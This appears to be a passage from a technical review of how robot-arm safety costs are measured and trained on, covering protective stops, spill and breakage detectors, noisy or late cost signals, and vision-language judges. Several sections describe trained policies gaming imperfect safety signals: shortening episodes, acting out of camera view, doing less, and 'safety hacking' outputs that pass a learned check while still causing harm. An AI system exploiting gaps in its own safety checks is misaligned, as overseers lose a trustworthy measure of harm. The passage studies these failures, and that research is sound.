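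### What a protective stop hides

A protective stop halts the arm when a signal passes a safety threshold. The Franka Research 3 has three kinds, which by the usual definitions cut power at once, brake and then cut power, or brake and keep the power on. Its datasheet lists safety functions that limit position, speed and distance, but none that limits contact force. The datasheet's list of collaborative modes also omits power and force limiting, which allows contact with people. Research software can still use the arm's torque sensors to trigger a stop, but this is not a certified safeguard for people.

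Suppose the arm leans on a cupboard and the force rises by 1,000 newtons per second. If the safety stop triggers at 100 newtons and takes 50 milliseconds to react, the force peaks at about 150 newtons. A cost that counts only force above 200 newtons is then zero, even if the policy would have pushed with 600 newtons without the stop. A policy that would have levelled off at 120 newtons also gets a cost of zero, so the stop protects the cupboard but hides the difference between the two policies.

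A sharp blow can end before the stop takes effect, so the damage still happens, and a slow force estimate may record only a small part of the peak. A cost built from these readings could then be zero for both the slow push, because the robot stopped in time, and the sharp blow, because the sensor missed it.

The simplest correction is to record every stop as an event with its own cost. If 20 of 100 attempts end in a stop and no recorded force exceeds the 200-newton limit, anywhere from 0 to 20% of the attempts could have exceeded it without the stops. Reporting that range is more honest than reporting zero. An engineer who saves the arm's speed and position and the policy's next commands could replay the stopped attempts in simulation to narrow the range, although the result would depend on the simulator's contact model.

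Zhang and colleagues say that detailed data on contact failures and near misses are scarce, and protective stops are probably one reason. The recording should also continue after the arm stops because, as Haddadin and colleagues point out, a robot that simply stops can leave a person blocked or constrained. If the arm has pinned someone's hand against the shelf, a record that ends at the stop won't show how long the hand stayed there.

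## Learned detectors of drops, spills and breakage

To assign a cost to spills and breakage on a real robot, engineers train a detector, a program that estimates from images, sound or touch whether one of these events has happened or is about to. Force sensing can miss these events. When a plate hits a shelf, a wrist sensor can give much the same force reading whether or not the plate cracks, and when a robot pours from a cup, the cup gets lighter at the same rate whether the liquid lands in the bowl or on the table.

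### From labelled clips to a cost

To build a detector, designers record the robot at work and label the frames or clips that show a drop, spill or breakage. They then train a model to give harmful clips higher scores than harmless ones, and choose a threshold above which the score raises an alarm. Recall is the share of harmful events that raise an alarm, and precision is the share of alarms that are correct. Both need to be measured on recordings that the model never trained on, preferably with different objects.

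The simplest cost is 1 for each alarm. A puddle stays in view after a spill and can set off repeated alarms, so the whole spill should count as one event. Using the detector's score as the cost avoids the need for an alarm threshold, but small errors add up. A score of 0.02 at each of 200 steps where nothing goes wrong totals 4, four times the cost of one spill counted once with a score of 1.

### Cameras

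Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a spill detector for a Franka arm that picks up an open bag of Skittles. They made 1,300 recordings with two cameras: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of careful lifts, and 150 in which a person deliberately made the robot spill the sweets. They labelled the spills by hand and trained a small classifier on features from a pretrained image network. Its training loss is

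$$\mathcal L=\frac{1}{N_{\text{safe}}}\sum_{\text{safe}}\max(0,\ \delta-\ell)+\frac{1}{N_{\text{spill}}}\sum_{\text{spill}}\max(0,\ \delta+\ell)$$

Here ℓ is the classifier's output, which should be above δ for safe frames and below −δ for frames that show a spill. N is the number of frames of each kind. Each sum is divided by its own count, so the spill frames have the same total weight as the safe ones, even if there are far fewer of them.

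This classifier registers the harm itself, so its output turns negative only once sweets are on the table. To get a warning, Nakamura and colleagues add a world model, a network that predicts how an action will change what the cameras show. They then compute a value V for the current state z:

$$V(z)=\min\left\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\right\}$$

where z′ is the predicted state after action a. V is the lowest margin the robot will reach if it acts as safely as it can from now on. A negative V means that a spill is coming whatever the robot does, although nothing has spilled yet. In a simulated test with blocks, the classifier flagged step 28, when two blocks had fallen over. V turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

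On the real arm, a safety policy took over whenever V for the predicted next state fell to 0.3 or below. This cut the number of attempts with a spill by 63.6% when the task policy grasped the bag by the wrong end, which fits a fall from 11 to 4 in 15 attempts. In all but one of the remaining spills, less than 5% of the bag's contents spilled. The system runs 15 times a second. It also worked with bags of other colours and against other backgrounds, though results from a bag of sweets may not carry over to something as different as a cup of coffee. These results measure the detector and the safety policy together. Nakamura and colleagues also report an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.984, but for a simulated car avoiding a round obstacle.

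Drops seem to be easier to detect than collisions. *FRAMES* (2026), a system that helps humanoid robots recover from failures, includes a monitor that correctly classified ten dropped objects and ten stable holds. It also detected all ten collisions during an approach but raised a false alarm in three of the ten approaches without a collision. A dropped object is visibly out of place, while a near miss and a light touch can look the same on camera.

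### Microphones

Impact sounds start abruptly and fade quickly, and *Multimodal Contact Detection using Auditory and Force Features for Reliable Object Placing* (2020) notes that they carry information about an object's material, shape and size as well as the force of the impact. Microphones also sample much faster than cameras. In *Hearing Touch* (2024), four contact microphones on a Franka gripper each took 32,000 readings a second, while the camera took 30 images a second. A 5-millisecond crack can fall between two images but spans 160 readings from each microphone. *Hearing Touch* uses the sound to help a policy do its task, not to detect harm.

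Inceoglu, Aksoy and Sariel (2023) combined sound with vision in *Multimodal Detection and Identification of Robot Manipulation Failures*. They recorded a Baxter robot pushing, placing, pouring and stacking objects 324 times, with a depth camera on its head and a microphone on its torso. Their labels include 77 collisions, 28 overturned objects, 25 overflows and 20 spills. Another 22 failures are misses, in which the robot failed to push or grasp the object and probably did no harm. The table shows how well each input separated failures from successes, and the F1 score for identifying the type of failure.

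| Input | Precision | Recall | F1 for type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour images | 77% | 76% | 0.66 |
| Depth images | 69% | 68% | 0.69 |
| Colour and depth | 78% | 76% | 0.68 |
| Sound | 68% | 65% | 0.68 |
| All three | 87% | 86% | 0.80 |

Sound was the weakest input for detection, but adding it to the other two raised the score by about ten points. These margins are uncertain. Every recall figure is a multiple of 1/37, which suggests a test set of only 37 recordings, although the 20% share of the data described would be about 65. With 37, one recording changes the result by 2.7 points. When Inceoglu and colleagues fed the full model different frames from the same recordings, its F1 score for detection averaged 0.81 instead of 0.87. An earlier version, in *FINO-Net* (Inceoglu, Aksoy and colleagues, 2020), reached 98.6% accuracy on 229 recordings. The large drop after adding recordings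 is a reason not to rely on a single small test.

The model uses four pairs of colour and depth images from the robot's approach and four from its retreat, so much of what it detects is the aftermath. It often confuses overflows with spills because both leave the contents on the table. Its predictions are most reliable near the end of a movement, so it is better suited to scoring an episode than to stopping one. In a longer demonstration with some unfamiliar objects, the robot put a container away successfully but knocked it against another. The version of the model that uses sound wrongly reported a failure, but the version without sound did not.

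That mistake is hard to avoid when sound is used as a proxy for harm, because most successful placements also make a noise. None of the labels covers breakage, so the model can at best detect the impact that precedes it. A detector for the sound of breaking would need recordings of dishes breaking while the robot's motors are running.

### Touch and slip

An object usually slides in the fingers before it falls, so a slip detector detects a common precursor to a drop. Two fingers that each press with a force N can hold up a weight of at most 2μN, where μ is the friction coefficient. With 20 newtons per finger and a μ of 0.5, the limit is 20 newtons, well above the weight of a 3-newton glass. If soap lowers μ to 0.05, the limit falls to 2 newtons and the glass slides.

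A tactile sensor that measures both pressure and sideways force can track how close the grip is to slipping, but only if the friction coefficient μ is known. Detectors can instead use small vibrations, or movement at the edge of the contact patch, which tends to slide before the centre. Labels are fairly easy to collect because an engineer can pull an object through the fingers without breaking it and track a marker on the object to record when it moves.

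Speed matters more for a slip detector than for a spill detector. An object that loses all its support falls 2 centimetres, about the height of a finger pad, in 64 milliseconds. A tactile camera at 30 frames a second captures about two images in that time. If friction still carries 80% of the weight, the same slide takes 143 milliseconds, long enough for about four images, and the gripper has a better chance of tightening before the object leaves the pads.

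### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model can judge a recording without being trained on the specific harm. The designer gives it images and asks whether something went wrong, so the wording of the question determines what counts as harm. *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* (2025) asks whether the robot completed the task and describes failure as leaving the task incomplete. That definition would count a robot as successful if it shelved a glass as instructed but broke the one beside it.

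*Guardian* (2025), a vision-language model for detecting failed manipulation, flagged 76% of failed executions and wrongly flagged 9% of successful ones. It caught 96% of failures in which the robot made no progress, but only 61% of those in which the robot handled the right object but left it in the wrong state or place. This weakness matters for harm detection because a chipped plate or a cup on its side is also an object left in the wrong state.

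### ShieldVLA's rubric scores

*ShieldVLA* prompts Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, with several narrow questions about each image instead of one general question about safety. For robots that drive around obstacles, the questions cover how close the obstacle is (weight 5), whether the robot is heading towards it (4), contact (5), hidden parts of the obstacle (2) and room to manoeuvre (3). The model scores each from 0 to 1, so the weighted sum ρ ranges from 0 to 19. For a robot arm reaching past a cylinder, the questions cover closeness and overlap. Most of these questions concern precursors of a collision.

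To turn ρ into a training target, *ShieldVLA* fits two numbers, a and b, using one safe-or-unsafe label per episode:

$$P(\text{unsafe}\mid\rho)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\rho+b)}},\qquad \hat\ell=-(a\rho+b)$$

The target ℓ̂ is positive for images that look safe. If a = 0.5 and b = −5, an image with ρ = 7.8 would have an estimated 25% chance of being unsafe and a target of 1.1. For the fit, every frame gets its episode's label, so the first second counts as unsafe even if the robot doesn't hit anything until a minute later.

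*ShieldVLA* evaluated the scores with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe frame gets a worse score than a randomly chosen safe one. Random guessing gives 0.5. On 9,344 frames from simulated homes, the AUROC was 0.548, and the rank correlation between the scores and each episode's actual safety cost was weak, at 0.27.

The 0.548 is hard to interpret because this test also copies episode labels to frames. Suppose 5% of the frames in unsafe episodes show real danger. A perfect judge that gave those frames a high score and all others the same low score would reach only 0.525. The prompt may also have inflated the scores of harmless frames, because the published version for these homes states that the simulator has already detected a collision or violation.

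A check used 160 selected views from a small wheeled robot close to an obstacle, with the true distance supplied by the simulator. The AUROC was 0.512 with the original five questions and 0.608 with two more. A larger model had proposed the extra questions after comparing pairs of frames that the scores ranked in the wrong order. The published procedure uses the same set of frames to generate the questions and to measure the gain, so 0.608 may be optimistic. *ShieldVLA* reports no such check for the robot arm.

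The trained policies became safer, but this is weak evidence that the scores are accurate. On the wheeled robot, a smaller scoring model with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.55, which is close to chance, produced a policy with 56% success and an average cost of 7.6. The larger model's policy had 54% success and an average cost of 6.9.

*ShieldVLA* also replaced the rubric scores with a binary collision signal from the simulator. On the arm task, the rubric scores gave higher success (45% against 25%) but also a higher cost (3.5 against 1.2), so this result is weak support for using the rubric around fragile objects, such as in a kitchen full of glasses. *ShieldVLA* states that the binary signal collapsed success on three of the four tasks, but its reported figures show a large fall on only two. On an object-fetching task, the binary signal gave higher success (60% against 49%).

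### SafeDojo's cost head

*SafeDojo* trains a detector that covers only contact with an obstacle. A large video model encodes recent images as an array of numbers, its internal state. A small network, the cost head, takes that state and the policy's next eight actions and predicts the probability of contact at each step. It predicts contact before the robot moves, so it also detects a precursor of damage.

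The labels come from the simulator's contact records. For each of SafeLIBERO's four groups of tasks, the training data include 750 episodes with a collision and 750 without. On held-out data, the AUROC ranged from 91.3% to 97.0%. These scores aren't comparable with *ShieldVLA*'s, because *SafeDojo* had an exact label for every step and tested on the kind of scene it trained on.

*SafeDojo* gives no precision, recall or false-alarm rate. If the scores for contact and non-contact steps follow normal distributions with equal variance, a threshold that catches 90% of contact steps would also flag roughly 8.5% of non-contact steps in the best group of tasks and 26% in the worst.

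*SafeDojo* computes the cost of each imagined episode by averaging its 16 highest contact probabilities, and sets a budget of 0.2. On a task of moving a bowl to a plate, the trained policy's average predicted cost was 0.10, but the same policy hit the obstacle in 28% of simulator episodes. The two numbers have different units, and reading the predicted cost as a collision rate would badly understate how often the policy collides.

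In 50 attempts on real Franka arms, *SafeDojo*'s policies completed the task 38 times, 35 of them without touching the obstacle. They used no recordings of real collisions, which suggests that staging collisions may not be necessary. Because the labels are binary, the cost head can't distinguish a light touch from a hard blow.

### Precision when harm is rare

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if the harm is rare enough. Suppose a detector catches 90% of breakages but also raises an alarm in 5% of the placements where nothing breaks. The table applies these rates to 10,000 placements.

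| Placements with a breakage | Breakages caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 500 | 1.8% |

Tests with equal numbers of failures and successes make precision look much better than it would be in a home. The monitor in *FRAMES* raised 52 alarms across 50 failures and 50 successes, and 48 of them (92%) were correct. If only 1% of attempts failed and the monitor's error rates stayed the same, about 11% of its alarms would be correct, compared with about 8% for *Guardian*. Small tests also leave the false-alarm rate uncertain. The four false alarms in the 50 *FRAMES* successes give a rate of 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 19%.

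When 1% of placements end in a breakage, the detector in the table raises 585 alarms for every 100 breakages. A budget on alarms would therefore mostly limit false alarms, unless the designer corrected it for the detector's errors.

Detectors that run on every frame need much lower false-alarm rates. At 0.1% per frame, a 200-frame episode has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm if the false alarms are independent. Requiring three alarms in a row removes most isolated false alarms but adds two frames of delay, or 0.13 seconds at 15 frames a second. This requirement doesn't remove persistent false alarms, such as those caused by glare that looks like a puddle for the whole episode.

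Low precision can still be acceptable. If each stop wastes 10 pence of time and a correct one prevents a £5 breakage, stopping saves money when more than 2% of alarms are correct. The precision of the detector in the table is above 2% when one placement in 100 ends in a breakage, and just below it when one in 1,000 does. This reasoning applies only if the detector warns early enough to prevent the harm.

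### Where the labels come from

Staging accidents gives real images and sounds, but breakage is expensive to stage because each plate breaks only once. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector's recall is above 95% takes at least 59 staged breakages, even if the detector catches every one. Spills cost less because someone can put the sweets back in the bag. Staged accidents may also look different from real ones, since a person who spills on purpose will probably repeat a few obvious mistakes, while a policy may make others.

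Simulation provides thousands of labelled accidents at no risk, but only for harms that the simulator represents. A damage model such as DamageSim can label the time step at which a wineglass should break, but the simulated glass still looks intact. A camera-based detector trained on those images could learn which movements come before a breakage but not what broken glass looks like.

Human review works on ordinary recordings and can catch harms that nobody planned for, but it is slow and misses damage that doesn't show on video, such as a hairline crack in a dish. Someone has to inspect the objects afterwards to find that damage. Large workplaces may be the best source of real accidents. *ARMBench* (2023) contains images and videos from more than 235,000 robot picks in an Amazon warehouse, covering over 190,000 different objects, and includes defect detection as one of its test tasks.

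Some detectors need no harm labels because they learn from successful demonstrations and flag departures from them. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) represents a scene as a graph of objects and measures how far their movements and relations depart from those in good demonstrations. Across six tasks, this worked better than detectors that compare whole images. *RAFAIL* (2026) also learns relations between objects from successful demonstrations. Its balanced accuracy on three real tasks was 73.4% (the average of its accuracy on failures and its accuracy on successes). It can miss small errors in an object's position, such as a glass left slightly over the edge of a shelf. Both methods also depend on the demonstrations being harmless.

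### One judge or many detectors

A single general judge is appealing because homes contain far more ways to do harm than anyone can label. A vision-language model can answer a new question about candles or wet floors as soon as someone writes it, and a wrong answer can suggest how to improve the question. But *Guardian* has difficulty with final states and *ShieldVLA* has a low AUROC, so neither is a good basis for a cost that training will try to minimise. *ShieldVLA*'s scoring run also took about half a second of processor time per image, which is fast enough for labelling recordings but too slow to stop a falling glass.

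Narrow detectors can be much faster. *SafeDojo*'s cost head has about 1 million parameters, compared with roughly 8 billion for *ShieldVLA*'s scoring model, although the cost head depends on a 14-billion-parameter video model for its input. Engineers can also test a narrow detector against a clear definition of the harm. However, each detector needs its own labels, and false alarms add up. If ten detectors each raised a false alarm in 1% of episodes and their errors were independent, almost 10% of episodes would have at least one false alarm.

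For a household arm, narrow detectors seem better for slips, spills and contact, where labels can be obtained and a fast response can prevent damage. A general judge is more useful for searching recordings for harms nobody has listed, with a person checking what it finds. If the same kind of harm keeps appearing, the checked recordings can be used to train a narrow detector for it.

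## Training on noisy, late and incomplete cost signals

Under a cost budget, random scatter in detector readings around the true cost (noise) mostly slows training, while readings that are too high or too low on average (bias) change how much harm the budget permits. Readings that arrive after the action that caused the harm (delay) can cause the cost to be attributed to the wrong action. The policy receives no penalty for harm the detector misses.

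### Noise, and how thresholds turn it into bias

Averaging the cost over many training episodes reduces zero-mean noise but not a steady error. Suppose each step's cost has an independent, zero-mean error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard deviation of the error is then about 1.4 for a 200-step total and about 0.14 for the average of 100 such totals. A steady error of 0.02 per step adds 4 to every total, and therefore 4 to the average.

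A threshold can turn zero-mean noise into bias. Suppose the cost is any positive force reading on a bystander object, and the sensor noise has a standard deviation of 1 newton. When the robot touches nothing, only the positive errors count, so the cost averages 0.4 newtons per step, or 80 over 200 steps. A binary limit has a similar problem. If an arm presses with a steady 190 newtons and the noise has a standard deviation of 10, about 16% of readings exceed a 200-newton limit. At 210 newtons, about 16% of readings fall below the limit despite a real violation. These errors don't cancel, because a trained policy probably spends more time just below the limit than just above it, which produces more false violations than missed ones.

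Averaging 25 readings before applying the limit cuts the standard deviation of independent noise to a fifth and removes nearly all of these false violations, but it also lowers the measured force of short impacts. Using an episode's peak reading preserves short impacts but exaggerates noise, because the highest of 200 independent noise values averages about 2.7 standard deviations above zero.

The same effect can occur in *ShieldVLA*, which trains a network to predict the lowest future safety margin. One falsely low margin can lower the predictions for the steps before it. Where the prediction falls below a cutoff, the method ignores the task reward and trains the policy only to regain safety, so a false alarm can stop the policy from learning the task at those steps.

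### A budget that no policy can meet

Suppose a policy does harm in 0.5% of the 200 steps in an episode, so its true expected cost is 1.0. A detector catches 60% of the harmful steps and raises a false alarm on 2% of the harmless ones. The expected reported cost is

$$200\,(0.005\times 0.6+0.995\times 0.02)=0.60+3.98=4.58$$

Over 200 steps, a policy that never does harm still has a reported cost of 200 × 0.02 = 4.0. If the designer sets a budget of 1 on the reported signal, even this policy exceeds it, so the multiplier keeps rising and the task reward has less and less influence on training.

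The policy can still lower its reported cost by shortening the episode. At 0.02 false alarms per step, a harmless 50-step episode has a reported cost of 1.0. Training may therefore favour rushing the glass onto the shelf, or ending the attempt early if the task allows it.

Missed harm instead makes the reported total too low. With 60% recall and no false alarms, a budget of 1 on the reported cost allows a true cost of up to 1.67.

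### Correcting for known error rates

If the designer knows the detector's error rates, they can recover the true rate of harm. Let p be the share of steps with harm, q the share with an alarm, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate. Alarms come from harmful steps that the detector catches and harmless steps that it wrongly flags, so

$$q=rp+f(1-p)\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad p=\frac{q-f}{r-f}$$

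In the example, q is 4.58/200 = 0.0229, which gives p = 0.0029/0.58 = 0.005, the correct rate. The designer can also leave the signal uncorrected and raise its budget from 1 to 4.58, provided every episode has 200 steps.

*Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) applies this idea to each reward separately, replacing each reported reward with a surrogate whose average equals the true reward. In the cost example, an alarm would count as (1 − 0.02)/0.58 = 1.69 and a step without an alarm as −0.034. For a continuous signal, the method divides the range into intervals and uses a table of the probabilities that a value in one interval is reported in another. Finer intervals reduce rounding error but leave more probabilities to estimate. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends this model so that the perturbed rewards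 stay continuous, and notes that perturbations can change which policy is best.

The correction removes bias but amplifies noise. If errors are independent between steps, the corrected episode total has a standard deviation of about 3.6, compared with 1.0 for the true cost. Estimating the average cost with a standard error of 0.1 then takes about 1,330 episodes instead of 100.

The correction is also very sensitive to f when harm is rare. If new lighting raises the false-alarm rate from 2% to 2.5%, a harmless policy has a corrected cost of 1.72, which is over the budget. If the rate falls to 1.5%, the policy with a true cost of 1.0 has a corrected cost of −0.72.

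Training can itself cause such changes, because r and f depend on what the robot does. Suppose the policy starts to approach the shelf from an angle at which the forearm often blocks the camera, and recall falls from 60% to 30%. If the policy now does harm in 1% of steps, twice as often as before, q is 0.01 × 0.3 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0228. The formula still uses the old recall and gives a cost of 0.97, so the policy appears to meet a budget of 1 although its true cost is 2.

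The designer must therefore re-estimate both rates on recordings from the current policy. Hand-labelling 100 episodes, or 20,000 steps, would give f to within about 0.1 percentage points, but that error alone would make the corrected total uncertain by about 0.34. Counting the harmful steps in the same labels would give the true cost to within about 0.1. The hand labels are therefore better than the corrected detector for checking a finished policy. The detector is useful mainly because training needs a cost for far more episodes than anyone can label.

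### When the cost arrives late

Suppose the gripper pushes a glass off balance at step 100, and the glass falls and breaks one second later, at step 120. The cost arrives while the gripper is harmlessly retreating, as with the falling knife in SafeVLA's rules.

*Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026), a survey, describes constraints on cumulative cost as a natural way to handle delayed feedback. The total is the same whether a cost arrives at step 100 or step 120, but training also requires identifying which action to change.

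With a common pair of settings (a discount factor of 0.99 and an averaging factor of 0.95), training assigns an action about 29% of a cost that arrives 20 steps later. The last movement of the retreat therefore gets more than three times as much of the cost as the push. Training can correct this over many episodes, because most retreats aren't followed by a crash, but breakages are rare, so the correction is slow.

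The cost critic, a network that predicts future cost from the current observation, can help training link a late cost to its cause faster. If the critic detects that a glass is tipping, its predicted cost rises at the moment of the push, and training attributes the cost directly to the push. The critic can't detect the tipping if the arm hides the glass.

A designer can instead relabel the recording before training on it. When a glass breaks, software can move the cost back to the last step at which the robot touched that glass. This works for a direct push, but if the arm nudged a bottle and the bottle tipped the glass, the software also has to trace contacts between objects.

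An event window is cruder but doesn't require knowing the cause. The designer spreads the total cost of 1 evenly over, say, the 30 steps before the breakage, so each step gets 1/30. In this example, a 30-step window includes the push, but a 10-step window would cover only the retreat. The recording also has to continue after the robot finishes, or a glass that falls a second later won't be counted.

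### Memory in the policy and in the cost estimate

A single image may not show whether a glass is standing still or starting to tip, so a policy without memory can't respond differently to the two. Recent images, or a network that carries a summary from step to step, can supply the missing information. The cost estimate needs the same history, especially when the arm has hidden the glass since pushing it.

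Another kind of memory records how much harm has already occurred. *Saute RL* (2022) adds the remaining safety budget to what the policy observes, so it can learn to act more carefully as the budget runs down. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the accumulated cost instead, and argues that penalties based on expected cost attribute costs poorly because they average over all trajectories. Both approaches depend on a reliable count. With the detector in the example, false alarms alone would use up a budget of 1 after about 50 steps.

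With memory, a model can also learn the cost of each step from a late label on the whole episode. *From Text to Trajectory* (2024) trains one network component to judge whether an episode breaks a written rule and another to assign the cost to individual steps. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) does this without a written rule, known cost or known limit. It only needs a person or program to label episodes, or the first part of an episode, as acceptable or not.

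Their network reads the episode in order and gives each step a factor p_t between 0 and 1. The product of the factors is the predicted probability that no violation has occurred. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum that fits the usual budget formula:

$$c_t=-\log p_t,\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t c_t\right]\le-\log D$$

D is the share of episodes that should be acceptable. For a D of 0.9, the budget is about 0.105, which is stricter than requiring 90% of episodes to be acceptable. Suppose the network assigns no cost to 95% of episodes and the maximum cost of 7 to one step in each of the others. The average cost per episode is 0.35, so the policy exceeds the budget.

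Low and colleagues tested the method on 12 simulated tasks with walking, driving and flying agents. They did not give the method the true cost or its limit of 25, and used them only to generate labels. Average cost was below 25 on all 12 tasks with the method, and on five with a simpler network that scored each step without memory. The learned costs tended to peak near the step where the true total crossed the limit.

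When a robot pushes a glass and it falls and breaks, it may be wrong to assign the cost to the step when the glass breaks, because the push caused the damage. With only a final label, the network can assign the cost to either step. If someone also labels the episode "not yet broken" between the push and the crash, the network learns to assign the cost after that label. More frequent labels could therefore locate the breakage more accurately in time but move the cost away from the push, although the cost critic can still connect the two.

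Final labels alone were also harder to learn from. With 5,000 of them, average cost exceeded the limit on two of four tasks and reached 50.8 on one. Low and colleagues also tested the method with some labels deliberately reversed, using 1,000 labelled episodes per run. They describe it as robust to moderate noise, but on a hopping task average cost rose from 18.0 to 33.9 with 5% of labels wrong and to 49.0 with 20% wrong. Average cost on the other three tasks stayed below 25 with up to 10% wrong, though reward fell on some.

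Errors in human labels are likely to be less regular. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) learns costs from feedback on long stretches of behaviour, but generates that feedback from the true cost and leaves tests with people to future work. In a small test by Low and colleagues, a person labelled 100 episodes per training run by whether a simulated runner fell. The resulting policies stayed upright in 67% of test episodes, compared with 50% for the method from *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* and 33% for the network without memory. None of these tests used a robot arm, and there seem to be no controlled experiments on noisy or delayed harm costs in manipulation.

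### Harm that the signal never includes

If a camera covers half of a shelf, a designer might double the reported cost to allow for the hidden half. This works only if harm is equally likely in both halves. Suppose one route to the target causes an average of one breakage per episode in the visible half, and another causes an average of two in the hidden half. Training under a budget will favour the second route, because its reported cost is zero. The detector correction can't fix this, since its formula needs a recall clearly above the false-alarm rate, and recall is zero in the hidden half.

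One remedy is to assign a cost to every step in which the camera can't see the objects near the arm. If 0.5% of visible steps cause harm, and each harmful step has a cost of 1, the designer could assign 0.01 to each unobserved step. One hundred unobserved steps would then add 1 to the episode's cost, twice the amount expected from 100 visible steps. The assigned cost will be too high on some shelves and too low on others, but it removes the advantage of working out of view.

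Someone can check for damage that no camera shows, such as a hairline crack, by inspecting the dishes after a random sample of episodes. Each inspected episode is then labelled damaged or undamaged, which is the kind of late label that *TraCeS* uses. If 300 inspected episodes have no damage, the true damage rate is probably below 1% (the 95% upper limit).

### CLIP scores in simulated driving

*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, by Samuel Tetteh and Cody Fleming, tests whether a general vision-language model can provide a warning before a collision, which a collision cost does not. The experiments use simulated driving and racing, not robot arms. The model is CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a piece of text. For each environment, Tetteh and Fleming gave it four descriptions of safe driving and four of danger, including one of a car about to crash.

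The "safe" score added a small bonus to the reward, scaled by how strongly CLIP favoured one group of descriptions over the other. The multiplier update included the "danger" score, averaged over each round of training. The simulator's own collision cost stayed the same, with a budget of 25 per episode. The table gives the share of test episodes with a cost above 100, which the study calls catastrophes.

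| Setting | Training runs per method | Without CLIP | With CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light traffic, small map | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% |
| Medium traffic and map | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| Dense traffic, large map | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% |
| Car among puddles and a moving box | 6 | 13.2% | 12.7% |

CLIP reduced the catastrophe rate only in dense traffic, by 3.2 to 21.8 percentage points (95% interval). The size of the reduction is uncertain because repeating the CLIP training with the same settings changed the catastrophe rate by 8.2 points.

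The danger score can't explain the improvement, since it had almost no effect on the multiplier. In the racing runs, it tightened the budget of 25 by about 0.001. Averaging also discards the order of events, so it would have removed the warning from even a perfect collision predictor.

Tetteh and Fleming then checked whether any score rose before a collision in the racing simulator. They looked 1 to 40 steps ahead, or up to 1.6 seconds, in 180 episodes from each of two policies. An AUROC above 0.5 would mean a score was higher before contact. All 96 values were between 0.149 and 0.497, so none of the scores rose.

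A useful "safe" score, though, should fall before a crash. When a lower score is taken to predict a crash, the AUROC is about 0.54 to 0.68 after adjusting for differences between episodes. The "danger" score fell too, so the images before a crash may simply have matched all the descriptions less well. This is weak evidence that the "safe" score can warn of a crash, and the study did not test whether the score could be used in training.

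CLIP was not a reliable detector of current contact either. Contact occurred in 1.08% of frames on the hardest track. A threshold on the strength of CLIP's preference flagged 87% of the contact frames, but fewer than 13% of its alarms were correct. This implies false alarms on more than 6% of contact-free frames. With these alarms as a binary cost, a 1,000-step episode without contact would have a cost above 60, over the budget of 25. These results come from the same frames used to calibrate the score, so the threshold could do worse on new frames.

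Policies could also lower cost by doing less. In dense traffic, 28.6% of episodes with CLIP had no collision cost but very little reward, compared with 5.2% without CLIP. On the hardest racing track, none of the 1,000 test episodes completed the first of seven stages. Across six training methods, average cost had a correlation of 0.99 with average progress towards the next goal, mostly because of the two methods that travelled furthest. The other four travelled similar distances but their costs differed by a factor of 2.5, so distance doesn't fully explain cost.

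With the method that had no safety constraint, the car travelled 5.7 distance units at an average cost of 342. With the CLIP method, it travelled 2.3 units at an average cost of 16. Cost per unit of distance also fell, from about 60 to 7. But the track has more barriers near the goals, and a car that stops early never reaches those barriers. A fair comparison would need policies that drive the same stretch of track or, for robot arms, shelve the same glasses.

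## Policies that keep their costs low and still cause harm

A harm cost shows when a policy breaks safety rules while completing its task. But a policy can also obey every rule and still break dishes, and the cost can't show this if it doesn't cover that kind of damage, even when its readings are accurate and arrive on time.

### Successful episodes that break a rule

In the tests by Fan and colleagues, the fifteen LIBERO policies with success rates above 90% were unsafe in 18 to 28% of episodes. On RoboCasa-365, each policy broke a rule in 38 to 56% of its successful episodes.

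More successful policies weren't reliably safer. In LIBERO, GR00T-N1.7 completed 94.2% of episodes and OpenVLA-7B completed 69.4%, but GR00T-N1.7 was safe in 72.0% of episodes, compared with 77.4% for OpenVLA-7B. Five RoboCasa-365 policies that faced the same starting states had success rates from 43.1% to 81.9%, yet each was safe in 49 to 52% of episodes.

Fan and colleagues conclude that a higher success rate does not make a policy safer. Those five policies were about equally unsafe per completed task, since 45.5 to 47.5% of each policy's successes broke a rule. However, the most successful policy also completed the most tasks without breaking a rule (44.2% of episodes, against 23.1% for the least successful).

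The share of successes that count as unsafe depends on the limits. When Fan and colleagues loosened all the limits together to very lenient values (500 newtons, 50 millimetres, 30 degrees and 176 newton-metres), the average share of LIBERO successes that broke a rule fell from 19.6% to 2.4%. On RoboCasa-365 it fell from 46% to 19%. Most of the unsafe successes in LIBERO were therefore moderate violations, while many of those in RoboCasa-365 were more severe.

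In Balaji and colleagues' test on a real Franka robot, the policy trained without damage feedback completed 14 of 20 attempts, but only one safely. The policy trained on filtered demonstrations completed 15, 13 of them safely.

Fan and colleagues suggest two likely causes. Training reduces the error in the robot's actions or final position, and the success check often ignores force, tilt and the movement of other objects. Neither penalizes a dangerous route to the goal.

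### How a search finds the gaps in a safety check

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) defines *safety hacking* as behaviour that passes a learned safety check but violates the true safety requirement. The paper concerns systems that generate several candidate outputs and pick the best one that passes the check.

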